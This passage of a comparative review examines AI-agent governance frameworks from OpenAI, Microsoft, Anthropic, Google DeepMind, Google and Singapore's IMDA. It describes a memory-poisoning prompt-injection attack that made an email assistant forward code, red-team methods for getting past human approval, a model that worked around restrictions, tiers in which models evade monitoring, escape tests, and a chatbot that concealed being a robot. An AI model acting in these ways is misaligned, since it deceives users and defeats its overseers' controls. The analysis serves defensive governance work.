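The model developer is responsible for an agent's default behaviour, though the deployer can adjust it through instructions. A user who wants a cake won't explain every preference, so the agent needs common-sense assumptions, such as that people don't want it to spend their money unasked. It should also choose the least disruptive way to reach a goal and ask when it is unsure. But constant questions annoy users and can lead them to reveal sensitive information. Some systems also tell people what they seem to want to hear. When a deployer uses a model in a way its developer never intended, it is unclear which of them should have supplied a missing default.

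Legibility means that the deployer lets the user see what the agent did and why. A ledger of actions slows the agent less than requiring approval does, and it suits reversible actions. The agent's written reasoning is harder to trust, because early research found that models don't always rely on it. It can also run to thousands of words per action. An agent asked to explain itself afterwards is likely to invent an explanation.

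Few users will read a full record of what an agent does, so the deployer or the user can set up automatic monitoring, in which a second AI system checks the first. Using the same model for both could at least double the computing cost. A smaller monitor is cheaper but may miss misbehaviour, and deployers that compete on price may be tempted to use one anyway. An email that hijacks a purchasing agent could also hijack the monitor that reads it, and the attack would go unnoticed. Monitoring can also endanger users' privacy, and an authoritarian government could use it to control people.

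Attributability is the ability to trace an agent's actions to a person, and the paper does not say who should be responsible for it. It suggests giving each agent a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, that leads to its user. Third parties would do much of the enforcing. For example, a supplier could refuse a large order from an agent without an identifier. Identification would stay optional in many other settings to protect anonymity. Criminals would have strong incentives to forge identifiers, and someone attacked by a hacker's agent would have no chance to ask for one.

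Interruptibility requires the deployer to ensure that the user can always stop the agent, either entirely or by withdrawing one power, such as access to a payment card. If the user can't or won't act, the deployer and the compute provider, which operates the chips, are the backups. They might share responsibility for continuing harm they could have stopped. Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause problems. For example, if it has invited only two of the five people to a meeting, those two will still expect the meeting to happen. The agent could prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script that notifies the two guests, but this gets harder as tasks grow, and running the fallback may itself require an agent.

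### What the practices leave out

The seven practices leave out hijacking, so none is devoted to vulnerabilities, although Shavit and colleagues note that legibility could help a user notice an attempted manipulation. In his talk, Shavit said the practices also omit training models to pursue the right goals, because that field was changing too fast for anyone to set best practices.

The paper also discusses four indirect impacts, which come from many people using agents and which the practices can address only in part.

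- Adoption races occur when firms use unreliable agents because they fear that their rivals already do. If coding agents sometimes introduce security flaws, a whole industry can end up with vulnerable software although each firm would have preferred to go slower.
- Labour displacement may follow as agents turn more work into routine work. Agents could also make individual workers and small firms more productive, and the authors don't predict which effect will be larger.
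- The balance between offence and defence can shift. Human defenders can keep up with cyberattacks partly because the number of human attackers limits the number of attacks, and agents could remove that limit before they do much for defenders. The reverse is also possible.
- Correlated failures happen when many systems built on similar models and data go wrong together. A lender with enough staff to cover a chatbot that fails 1% of the time would have to stop making loans if every copy failed at once.

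The accountability principle covers only direct harms, so it is of little use in an adoption race, where the danger comes from firms' combined actions, like the rent increases that landlords collectively cause in Chan and colleagues' example. The race also weakens the seven practices, because a hurried firm can save money by cutting back on testing and monitoring.

### Attacks on agents

Microsoft has done much to fill the security gap. In April 2025 its AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, released *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues. The taxonomy lists 27 failure modes, 16 concerning security and 11 concerning safety. It separates failures that only agents can suffer, such as a malicious agent impersonating another one, from older problems that agents make worse. The team drew on its own attacks, reviews by other parts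 of the company and interviews with outside developers, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025).

Microsoft's categories don't match OpenAI's. Microsoft lists excessive agency as a security failure, and its example is a manager who asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee. The agent has full access to the personnel system, so it dismisses the employee. No attacker is involved, and OpenAI would call this a failure, not a vulnerability. Equating "security" with "vulnerability" when classifying the risks in the two documents will overstate how much of Microsoft's list concerns attackers.

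Bryan and colleagues also tested an attack on an email assistant with a memory. The attacker's message asked an ordinary question about documentation and added that the assistant should quietly forward future replies about the company's code to an outside address. The assistant saved this instruction to its memory. When ten later emails about code arrived, it forwarded the material in four cases and did not check its memory in the other six. The researchers then instructed it to check its memory before every reply, and the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. Unrelated emails went through normally, so the owner would have had little reason to suspect an attack. The test was small and used one model, GPT-4o, but it shows how an instruction meant to make an agent more careful can make it easier to exploit. A supplier could try the same attack on the purchasing agent with a note about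 new bank details.

Microsoft suggests requiring outside validation before the agent stores a memory. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* added seven entries to the company's list in June 2026, after a year of attacks on agents in use. The additions include tools whose plain-language descriptions contain hidden instructions, images that mislead agents working through a screen, and agents that claim permissions they don't have when dealing with other agents.

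Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made security one of the five principles in *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (August 2025). It uses classifiers, smaller programs that flag suspicious content, to detect prompt injection. Eight months later, in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), the company said that even several layers of defence were no guarantee. It urged customers to think about which tools, data and permissions they give an agent. In effect, the customer has to apply least privilege because the model can't reliably recognise an attack.

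### Principles that became product features

The other four principles in Anthropic's framework are human control, transparency, alignment with what people want, and privacy. The first three correspond to practices in OpenAI's 2023 white paper, and Anthropic illustrates some of them with features of Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code can read files in its working folder by default but must ask before it changes anything, though users can grant lasting permission for routine tasks. It also shows its planned steps in a to-do list as it works, which is a simple form of legibility. Privacy is not one of OpenAI's seven practices. The white paper mainly discusses how monitoring agents and asking users questions can reduce privacy, whereas Anthropic worries that an agent could learn a secret in one department and reveal it in another.

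Approval has needed the most redesign. By April 2026 Anthropic had found that users sometimes tune out repeated requests, a risk raised in the white paper. It introduced Plan Mode, in which Claude Code presents its whole plan for the user to edit or approve before work starts. Reviewing one plan carefully may well be better than approving many requests carelessly. But the user can't review in advance an instruction that the agent later reads in a supplier's email, and has less reason to keep watching after approving the plan.

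Anthropic also trains its models to pause when a request is ambiguous. Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. This suggests that the training is moving Claude's behavior in the intended direction. However, the figures come from Anthropic and don't measure whether Claude asks when it matters.

Microsoft's experience gives less reason for confidence, since its red teams got past human approval more consistently than any other control. They wore reviewers down with requests, or divided a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to review. In several attacks, a message from outside led to a serious result, such as stolen data, without anyone doing anything after starting the agent. The findings can't show how often approval fails in ordinary use, because Microsoft gives no rates and skilled attackers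 hired to break a system will succeed more often than most criminals.

The company's recommendations are more specific than anything in the white paper. A system should split a compound action into its parts before it asks for approval. It should base the request on the commands the agent is about to run, because the agent's own description may be misleading. Actions that are hard to reverse should need stronger approval, and a sudden rise in requests should trigger an alarm. For the purchasing agent, this would mean showing the employee the supplier's account number and the total price instead of a sentence about restocking the warehouse.

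### Watching a whole task, and stopping it

Approving actions one at a time also fails when no attacker is present. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a July post, describes a model that staff used internally for tasks lasting hours or days. When the model met a restriction, it kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. Each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can halt the session until the user has looked at it. OpenAI also turned the observed failures into tests, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer and let users see more of what the model did.

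OpenAI checked the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since OpenAI did the judging, gave no figures and replayed only known failures. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays.

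*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. In the white paper, Shavit and colleagues expected computing to double if the same model did both the agent's work and the monitoring. A small software company that rents its models might pay a different price.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI said that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors all internal uses that involve tools. It regularly tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. For research work, it can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according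 to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

### Who answers now

The later documents mostly leave out the division of responsibility that was the white paper's purpose. Anthropic writes about its own products and Microsoft writes for engineers, security staff and risk managers, so neither had much reason to settle who should compensate a victim. OpenAI's main governance document of 2026 covers a different kind of responsibility.

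OpenAI (2026) introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, including a Californian law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The risks it addresses include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Losses as small as the price of a plane ticket are outside its scope.

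Loss of control, which the white paper treated as a worst case under interruptibility, now has three tiers. In the lowest tier, a model can complete complex tasks reliably but deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests. In the middle tier, it works about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade monitoring. In the top tier, it surpasses the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls most of this scale exploratory. Still, monitoring, the company's own remedy, can't be the main safeguard in the middle tier, because the model can evade it.

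The framework names OpenAI OpCo LLC as responsible for complying with the Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited as responsible for complying with the European code. This is more precise than anything in the white paper, but it leaves open who pays for a harm. The framework gives deployers and users no duties because it concerns models. Someone coding the document should therefore record the duties of deployers and users as out of scope, rather than record that OpenAI thinks users have no responsibility.

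After the incidents of the summer, OpenAI returned to the wider set of parties in a policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The paper asks governments to require model developers, the services that host models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. That would turn the practice missing in 2023 into a legal duty. The parties could still blame each other if a supplier's email hijacked the purchasing agent, because the manufacturing firm controls the inbox, the software company controls the agent's instructions and tools, and the developer controls the model that obeyed the email. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026, may show how a court treats the developer's share of responsibility.

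### The open questions of 2023

OpenAI offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for research on agents when it released the paper by Shavit and colleagues, in a programme that has since closed. The company documents that followed support these verdicts on some of the paper's main questions:

| Question in 2023 | Best answer in the later documents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| How can a user know enough to approve an action? | Approval of whole plans (Anthropic); requests written from the actual commands (Microsoft) | Partly answered; neither company reports how many more errors people catch |
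| How can a developer test a sandbox safely? | Strong models try to break out (OpenAI) | A method exists, but a successful escape would still be dangerous |
| How can a deployer check that a monitor works? | Replays of past failures (OpenAI) | Partly answered, for known failures only |
| How can others verify an agent's identity? | Cryptographic credentials for agents within one system (Microsoft) | Open when the agents belong to strangers |
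| How can an agent stop gracefully? | A fast cut-off for research work (OpenAI) | Open; a fast stop doesn't tidy up a half-finished task |
| How much testing is enough? | Limited release with close monitoring (OpenAI) | Open |
| How should the parties share responsibility? | Each secures what it controls (OpenAI) | Open for harms that several parties could have prevented |

The companies have become more modest about testing. OpenAI concluded in July that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so it releases a model to a few people first and withdraws it if necessary. Anthropic said in April that there was no rigorous, standard way to compare how well agents resist prompt injection, and that nobody independently verified the companies' own results. A firm choosing between two purchasing agents therefore can't tell from their makers' figures which is safer.

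OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to its models and monitoring systems. According to ITPro, political pressure contributed to the decision. The assessors will study whether models work covertly against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. The agreements don't cover agents that other companies build on OpenAI's models, where the deployer's choice of tools and permissions matters as much as the model developer's work.

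## Google DeepMind's account of advanced AI assistants

Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI asked who should be responsible for an agent's mistakes. Four months later, in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) asked the wider question of whose interests an agent should serve when those interests conflict. The paper is more than 200 pages long and has 57 authors, all but five of them with a Google affiliation. It covers assistants that people might consult about work, health or friendships, so it includes many harms that guidance for firms tends to leave out.

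### What counts as an assistant

Gabriel and colleagues define an assistant as an artificial agent that people talk to in ordinary language, and whose function is to plan and carry out a series of actions for a user, in one or more areas of life, as the user would expect. In their example, an assistant books a restaurant by asking about cuisine, place and time, checking the user's calendar, searching the web, offering options and filling in the booking form.

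The definition is based on function, so a system that keeps failing at its function is still an assistant. A definition based on ability would exclude a system just when it went wrong. The definition also leaves out moral criteria, so a harmful system can still be an assistant.

A user's expectations rule out more than their instructions do. An assistant should avoid methods that would surprise the user, and check with the user before trying one. The agent in OpenAI's example that bought a plane ticket for someone who wanted a cheesecake would fail this test, although nobody had told it not to buy the ticket.

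Chan and colleagues and OpenAI treat being an agent as a matter of degree, but under this definition a system either qualifies or doesn't. The purchasing agent qualifies as an assistant that a small group shares. The old stock program and the rent-setting algorithm that worried Chan and colleagues don't, because nobody can talk to them. If the DeepMind paper contains little about such algorithms, that is probably because they are outside its scope.

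### Four parties, and who gains at whose expense

Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what a person, or a group of people, wants. Gabriel and colleagues think this leaves out too many people. They describe alignment as a relation between the assistant, the user, the developer and society, and they call an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. They list six such cases, and add two in which someone suffers and nobody benefits. Applied to the restaurant assistant, the eight might look like this:

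| Who gains | Who loses | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | Talks the user out of cancelling, because it scores points for completed bookings |
| Assistant | Society | Makes up a hygiene scandal to end the user's indecision, and the user spreads the rumour |
| User | Society | Reserves ten tables and cancels nine at the last minute |
| Developer | User | Recommends whichever restaurant pays the developer the most commission |
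| Developer | Society | Hides restaurants that won't pay a fee, so small ones close |
| Society | User | Refuses to book for large groups because officials are nervous about gatherings |
| Nobody | User | Books the wrong evening |
| Nobody | Society | Skips restaurants whose websites are in a minority language |

The list doesn't include cases where the user gains at the developer's expense. Strong privacy protections might deprive a company of valuable data, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* says that such an assistant could be aligned with human values and still fail commercially.

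The word "disproportionately" is hard to apply. A developer has to earn money, and a user may not mind it earning a commission on a restaurant recommendation if the restaurant is good and the assistant mentions the payment. Gabriel and colleagues would settle such cases using principles, including laws and social norms, that come from a fair public process, but they concede that developers now choose many of these principles in private. The framework is therefore useful for identifying conflicts of interest but much less useful for resolving them.

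In the lawyers' dispute about loyalty, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* argues that assistants should be "loyal but not too loyal" to their users, which is closer to Kolt's wider duty than to strict loyalty. It makes a related objection to the formula, from researchers at Anthropic, that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. According to the paper, the formula has worked well for chatbots but doesn't settle what an assistant should do when helping one person harms another, or when an honest answer would expose somebody's secret.

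These four parties differ from OpenAI's. "Developer" here covers both the AI company that trained the model and the software company that built the purchasing agent. The assistant counts as a party, though the paper assumes that nobody can wrong it. "Society" includes users as well as third parties. In a table with OpenAI's columns, DeepMind's "developer" would appear twice, and the paper gives no basis for deciding which company should fix a biased purchasing agent.

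### Harms that the user agrees to

Most security controls check whether someone authorised an action. Such checks would not prevent several of the harms in the DeepMind paper, because the user approves every step.

An assistant may manipulate people because it seems knowledgeable, knows a great deal about them or can exploit an anxiety. It may also hide its purpose, as when a fitness assistant claims to look after the user's health but also tries to keep them in the app. Gabriel and colleagues cite a 2023 OpenAI report of a chatbot that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out, after reasoning that it should not reveal it was a robot. They suggest having assistants cite sources, restricting flattery and bullying, and limiting what assistants remember, though they admit that limiting memory also makes an assistant less useful.

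Human-like design makes people easier to influence. Users who hear an assistant describe its feelings may conclude that it cares about them and tell it things they would otherwise keep private. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* therefore recommends that assistants always identify themselves as AI and never claim to have thoughts or feelings.

Dependence can be emotional or material. A user may find it painful to leave an assistant, or impractical because the assistant runs their calendar, correspondence and finances. Material dependence gradually shifts power to the developer, who can change the terms or close the service. The manufacturing firm faces the same risk if the employee who knew its suppliers leaves and only the purchasing agent can replace a supplier.

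The paper distinguishes trust in an assistant's competence from trust that it acts in the user's interests. Automation bias mainly concerns competence. An employee who checks every order for the right quantity and price may still never ask whether the agent favors suppliers that pay its developer, and a rule requiring human approval won't prompt the employee to ask.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* treats privacy as dependent on context. Information that is proper to share in one setting may be improper in another, and nobody has yet settled the norms for assistants that talk to other assistants. A restaurant needs to know about a diner's allergy but probably not the rest of their medical history. The principle of least privilege limits what an agent can read, but it doesn't determine which of those facts the agent should pass on.

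Unequal access can harm people who never use an assistant. For example, if assistants make it easy to arrange meetings with other users, users may begin to favour one another. Some people may have only a poor assistant, or may have to use one to reach a public service. Assistants could also reduce inequality, and the paper cites evidence that lower-skilled workers may gain the most from them.

### When everyone's assistant does its job

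Other harms appear only when many assistants act at once. *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, a blog post by Gabriel and Manzini (2024) that summarises the paper, describes a hypothetical case in which thousands of assistants try to book the same service at the same moment and crash it.

The paper describes a subtler problem with commitment. Two friends, Rita and Robert, want to eat at different restaurants. If Rita's assistant commits to her choice first and won't compromise, Robert has to give way. Over time he may trust Rita less, and neither may realise that the assistant is responsible. This matters little for dinner, but it would matter a good deal if Rita and Robert were elected representatives dividing a budget between schools and social care.

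Collective action problems arise when everyone would do best if all cooperated but each person gains by not cooperating. Developers can build some cooperative rules into assistants, such as paying for goods in a shop, because the law is clear. Other rules depend on habit and reputation, which might restrain software less than people. Without that restraint, automated ticket-buying software can buy up seats to resell at a profit.

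Assistants might also set off runaway processes, in which each reaction speeds up the next. On 6 May 2010 American shares lost about a trillion dollars of value between 2.32 pm and 2.47 pm. Many experts blame automated trading. The fall ended only when a circuit breaker paused the market, and prices recovered most of the loss within twenty minutes. Gabriel and colleagues want similar circuit breakers for assistants. They also see possible gains from coordination, such as assistants that share information to reduce traffic jams or run household appliances when green electricity is plentiful.

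### What the paper asks for

The paper ends with 24 recommendations, mostly for developers and policymakers. Researchers and the public have smaller roles, and the paper sets no separate duties for firms that deploy another company's assistant. Developers should test systems before release, let outside testers attack them, monitor them in use and be ready to disable them. Policymakers should fund research, improve public understanding of AI and consider laws on deceptive or political uses. Both groups should set up ways to report incidents.

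Few of these requests are precise enough for an outsider to check. One that is precise enough is the rule that an assistant must identify itself as AI. Age restrictions, a warning after long use and a "safe mode" that avoids high-risk topics come close, but the paper offers these as examples to consider. The advice to "exercise caution" with human-like features is more typical, and a company could claim to have followed it whatever it built. The recommendations set no numerical thresholds or deadlines.

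Part of the reason is that nobody knew how to measure the harms. The paper describes an "evaluation gap" in which developers mostly test the model alone, although many harms appear when people use it or when it spreads through society. For example, to learn whether an assistant improves someone's life, researchers would have to question users repeatedly over a long period. The paper makes a good case for such studies but could draw on few of them.

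### Later research on markets and delegation

DeepMind's later papers on agents focus more on the collective problems than the personal ones. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, including Gabriel, expect agents to trade with one another faster than people can supervise. They call the resulting markets a "sandbox economy" and ask whether it was designed or grew unplanned, and how permeable it is, meaning how easily events inside it can affect the ordinary economy. They expect a vast, permeable economy to emerge by accident, in which a flash crash could spread to the ordinary economy. No single company can prevent this, because permeability results from many people's choices.

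They propose deliberately designed markets, and illustrate one with two assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One assistant gives way, and the other pays it in a special currency that it can spend on something its user cares about more. This is an attractive way to settle a clash, provided that both users start with similar budgets and equally good assistants. They also cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals, so without safeguards, unequal access to capable assistants could lead to unequal results.

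Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, apply the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. They argue that AGI could first appear as a group of more limited agents with complementary skills, which they call "patchwork AGI", whereas most safety research assumes it will arrive as one system. Testing each agent alone could miss this kind of AGI. They again propose a controlled market, with audits, reputation systems and oversight.

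The third paper, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), argues that handing over a task should also mean handing over authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and limits. If the purchasing agent hired another agent to check a supplier's finances, the two would have to settle what the second could see and who would answer for its errors. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for governing agents' payments, lists nine requirements from this framework, including monitoring, proof that the work is complete and a way to undo it, and reports that putting them into practice remains an open task. Stressing that gap helps the case for *AESP*, which is presented as a way to fill it, but a framework of this kind does need someone to build it.

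### The same company's advice to product builders

Google's product-side guidance is much narrower. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) names two main risks. Rogue actions are unintended, harmful or policy-violating behaviour. An attacker may cause them through prompt injection, or the agent may misunderstand an instruction, for example by emailing the wrong Mike when a user says "email Mike". Sensitive data disclosure means revealing private information, for example when an attacker tricks an agent into hiding a secret in a web address and then visiting it.

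They answer these risks with three principles:

- Every agent needs identifiable human controllers. It must distinguish their instructions from text that it merely reads, and it should ask them to confirm critical actions such as large payments.
- An agent's powers need limits that change with the task. An agent helping with creative writing should be unable to delete files while it does so, even if it may delete them at other times.
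- People must be able to observe what an agent does and, where feasible, how it planned it. This requires secure logs of inputs, tools, outputs and reasoning.

Díaz and colleagues combine fixed rules in ordinary software with defences that rely on an AI model's judgement. The fixed rules can't anticipate every situation, and attackers can fool the model. An outside assessment, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), finds the approach strongest on prompt injection and the security of tools, and approves of enforcing rules outside the model's reasoning. Google has since applied the same idea to an open-source agent for customer returns. The agent's design assumes that someone may manipulate it, so safeguards outside the model verify its actions and block dangerous requests (Help Net Security, *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*).

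A software company could build most of this into the purchasing agent, which it could not do with the 2024 paper. But "alignment" has a narrower meaning here. Díaz and colleagues use it to mean that an agent's actions reasonably match what the user intended, and Google Cloud likewise tells developers to align agents with user intent. An assistant that reserves ten tables and cancels nine at its user's request is aligned in this sense, but misaligned in the 2024 paper's sense because it favours the user at the restaurants' expense.

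| Question | Gabriel and colleagues (2024) | Díaz and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an agent? | An agent that plans and acts for a user through ordinary language | A system that perceives, decides and acts towards a user's goals |
| What can go wrong? | Favouring one party unfairly, from manipulation to market crashes | Rogue actions and leaks of sensitive data |
| Who is harmed? | Users, non-users and society | Mainly users and the organisations whose data or systems the agent handles |
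| Who must act? | Developers and policymakers, with help from researchers and the public | Developers of agent products |
| With what force? | None; recommendations | None; recommended principles and controls |

The commission-seeking restaurant assistant is harder to classify. "Harmful" behaviour is broad enough to cover it, but the rogue actions that Díaz and colleagues describe come from attackers or misunderstandings, not from a developer's business model.

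Much of the contrast follows from each team's task. Software can check whether a payment exceeds a limit far more easily than whether someone has grown too attached to a chatbot. A security paper also doesn't have to cover loneliness or inequality, and their absence from it is no evidence that Google's product teams ignore them. Commercial incentives may also contribute to the difference.

Díaz and Olive (2025) call their security paper an "aspirational framework" in its abstract, so it shouldn't be read as a binding standard either. According to the Shostack + Friends Blog post *Google's approach to AI Agents*, the paper can serve as a high-level threat model, a map of what might go wrong and where, but its outline is very generic. A comparison needs both Google documents to represent the company accurately, because the research paper alone makes Google look committed to a broad social view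 of alignment, and the security paper alone makes it look unaware of one.

### Writing before the evidence

The main criticism of the 2024 paper is that it is speculative and not binding. Gabriel and colleagues accept that it is speculative. They call their method "sociotechnical speculative ethics", which means reasoning about a technology's likely effects from what is known about it, its users and the society around it. They expect to have missed some risks. They also acknowledge that experts did most of the writing, and that experiments and work with affected people could test their conjectures.

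*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* examines assistants before their effects are certain because companies were already adding them to platforms with billions of users. It warns that anyone who waited for certainty could be too late to change much. The paper cites the dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know what it will do, and by the time they know, it has become hard to change.

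This is a good reason to write early, but some of the paper's claims have much more evidence than others. The 2010 crash and the ticket-buying software were real. The paper also warned that attackers could hide instructions in emails to an assistant, and a year later Microsoft's researchers did this to an email assistant with a memory. The claim that assistants may slowly change the goals people pursue in life had far less evidence, because few people had used such assistants for long. A comparison should mark each harm as documented or conjectured instead of calling the whole paper speculative.

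A more serious weakness is that the recommendations are voluntary. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* argues that commercial incentives are likely to push developers towards assistants that please users in the short term and are hard to leave. Voluntary advice is least likely to work where that pressure is strongest. The chapter on cooperation suggests that a regulator might need the power to make a developer withdraw an assistant, much as aircraft makers must recall faulty products, but none of the 24 recommendations includes that power.

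## Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Like Google DeepMind's recommendations, Singapore's framework is not binding, but it is written for a much more specific reader. It addresses organisations that want to use an AI agent and must decide what the agent may do and who will supervise it. A typical example is a manufacturing firm that rents a purchasing agent. IMDA gives much less direct advice to the companies that train the models.

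The law firm briefing *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, from CMS, calls the framework a best-practice guide. The framework's wording is consistent with that, as it says organisations "should consider" most of the measures and "could" take others. IMDA attaches no penalty to ignoring them.

The framework's stated aim is to let organisations that manage the risks properly adopt agents with greater confidence. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described the aim of a set of testing initiatives in almost the same way in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). This aim explains why the framework covers how to deploy an agent in detail but has little on whether society should want one. A firm can still decide against using an agent. IMDA says that fixed-rule software suits some tasks better, and that some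 risk will always remain for the firm to accept or refuse.

### Familiar risks in new places

IMDA argues that the risks of agents are familiar ones. An agent is software built on a language model, so it inherits the weaknesses of ordinary software, such as SQL injection (slipping hostile commands into a database query), and those of language models, such as invented facts, bias and prompt injection. In an agent, though, these weaknesses show up in different places. Besides stating an invented fact, as a chatbot might, an agent may build a plan on it, call a tool that doesn't exist or give the right tool the wrong input.

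IMDA lists five kinds of harmful outcome:

- Erroneous actions, such as booking a medical appointment on the wrong date or writing flawed code.
- Unauthorised actions, which go beyond the agent's permitted scope, such as skipping an approval that company policy requires.
- Biased or unfair actions, for example in choosing suppliers, awarding grants or hiring.
- Data breaches, in which the agent exposes or alters sensitive data because an attacker exploits it or because it doesn't recognise the data as sensitive.
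- Disruption to connected systems, such as deleting a company's live code or flooding another system with requests.

These categories describe what a firm would see after something went wrong, so they are convenient for incident reports but less useful for choosing a remedy. If the purchasing agent pays a stranger's bank account against company policy, the firm can record an unauthorised action whether a forged email hijacked the agent or the agent misread an invoice. Filtering emails for hidden instructions won't stop the agent misreading invoices. The slow harms that worried Chan and colleagues would also be hard to fit into these categories.

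In October 2026, the government still regarded the risks as largely manageable under existing rules. The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* reports that Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that agents create new dimensions of risk but that existing guidelines and regulations apply. This view is reasonable for a single agent but weaker for groups of agents, because IMDA says researchers are still studying whether the risks from groups differ in kind.

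### Assessing and bounding the risks

IMDA's framework has four dimensions. In the first, a firm estimates the likelihood and severity of failure before deploying anything.

| Factor | Affects | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and use | Impact | Summarising internal meetings | Carrying out financial transactions |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Public information only | Customers' personal data, especially if the agent stores it between sessions |
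| Access to external systems | Both | Internal tools that trusted staff maintain | Outside services that could receive leaked data, or web pages that could carry hostile instructions |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Reading a database with a few set tools | Changing the database, or using a whole computer |
| Reversibility | Impact | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing outsiders or entering into a contract |
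| Autonomy | Likelihood | Following a set procedure | Choosing every step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Listing action points from a transcript | Applying a nuanced policy on sharing data |
| Outside supplier | Likelihood | An agent the firm built and can inspect | A vendor's agent with limited transparency |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent working in sequence | Several agents that decide together |

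IMDA gives no weights or scores and says the list is incomplete. Two firms could therefore rate the same purchasing agent differently, and a firm that wants a low rating has some leeway to reach one.

The firm then limits the agent. Besides applying least privilege, it can make the agent follow a written procedure, run risky work in a sealed environment and prepare a way to take the agent offline. IMDA also recommends giving each agent its own verifiable identity, linked to a supervising agent, a person or a department. The agent's permissions should be narrow and temporary, and it should be unable to pass them on. People should not be able to give an agent access they lack, so an employee who can't open the payroll records can't send the purchasing agent to read them.

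Existing identity systems can't yet handle all of this. Most assume one individual with fixed permissions, but an agent may serve several people with different rights or create further agents. Identifying a stranger's agent is even harder. AsiaOne reports that IMDA is working with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google to explore whether the Domain Name System, the internet's address book, could identify such agents.

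Dayos, which sells automation software, applied the first dimension to its own IT requests. Before launching an agent to handle them, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Dayos built the agent on its own platform, replaced its ServiceNow system in 45 days, and cut licensing costs by $121,000 a year.

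| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes a solution, and the user who raised the ticket confirms it or objects; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2 | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it |
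| 3 | 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions, releases of live software | Nothing |

This model is useful because it sets autonomy by task, so the same agent can reset a password on its own but is barred from security settings. But the percentages describe how Dayos divided the work, and the case study gives no error rates for any tier. Dayos also sells the platform it was using.

One boundary looks doubtful, since access requests are in the automatic tier and changes to permissions are in the forbidden one, with no explanation of how they differ. An engineer can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but by then the user may have read information they should not have seen.

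### Keeping people accountable

For the second dimension, IMDA divides the value chain into model developers, platform providers, system providers or app developers, tool providers, deployers and end users. The deployer, which OpenAI would call the user, remains accountable for what its agent does.

Within the deploying organisation, leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they may access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, while security teams set basic protections and attack the system to find weaknesses. Staff who use the agents follow the rules, attend training and report faults. For an agent that drafts sections of reports, PwC Singapore adds a "use case owner", who is accountable for whether the firm should use an agent for that job.

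IMDA relies mainly on contracts to manage risks from outside suppliers. A deployer should agree with its suppliers on their obligations for security, performance and data protection. It should also ask for logs and for separate credentials for each agent. If the supplier can't provide them, the deployer should consider another product or give the agent less access. The drug company MSD limits access by default. It confines agents that come with bought software to that software, because their makers may not have tested them across several platforms.

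That is good advice for MSD, which has 75,000 employees. A small manufacturer can rarely rewrite a software company's standard terms, so its only choice may be whether to rent the agent. IMDA doesn't set out what model developers or software companies owe when the contract doesn't specify it. If the purchasing agent then made the equivalent of OpenAI's plane ticket mistake, the manufacturer would be responsible for it and might have no way to recover the cost.

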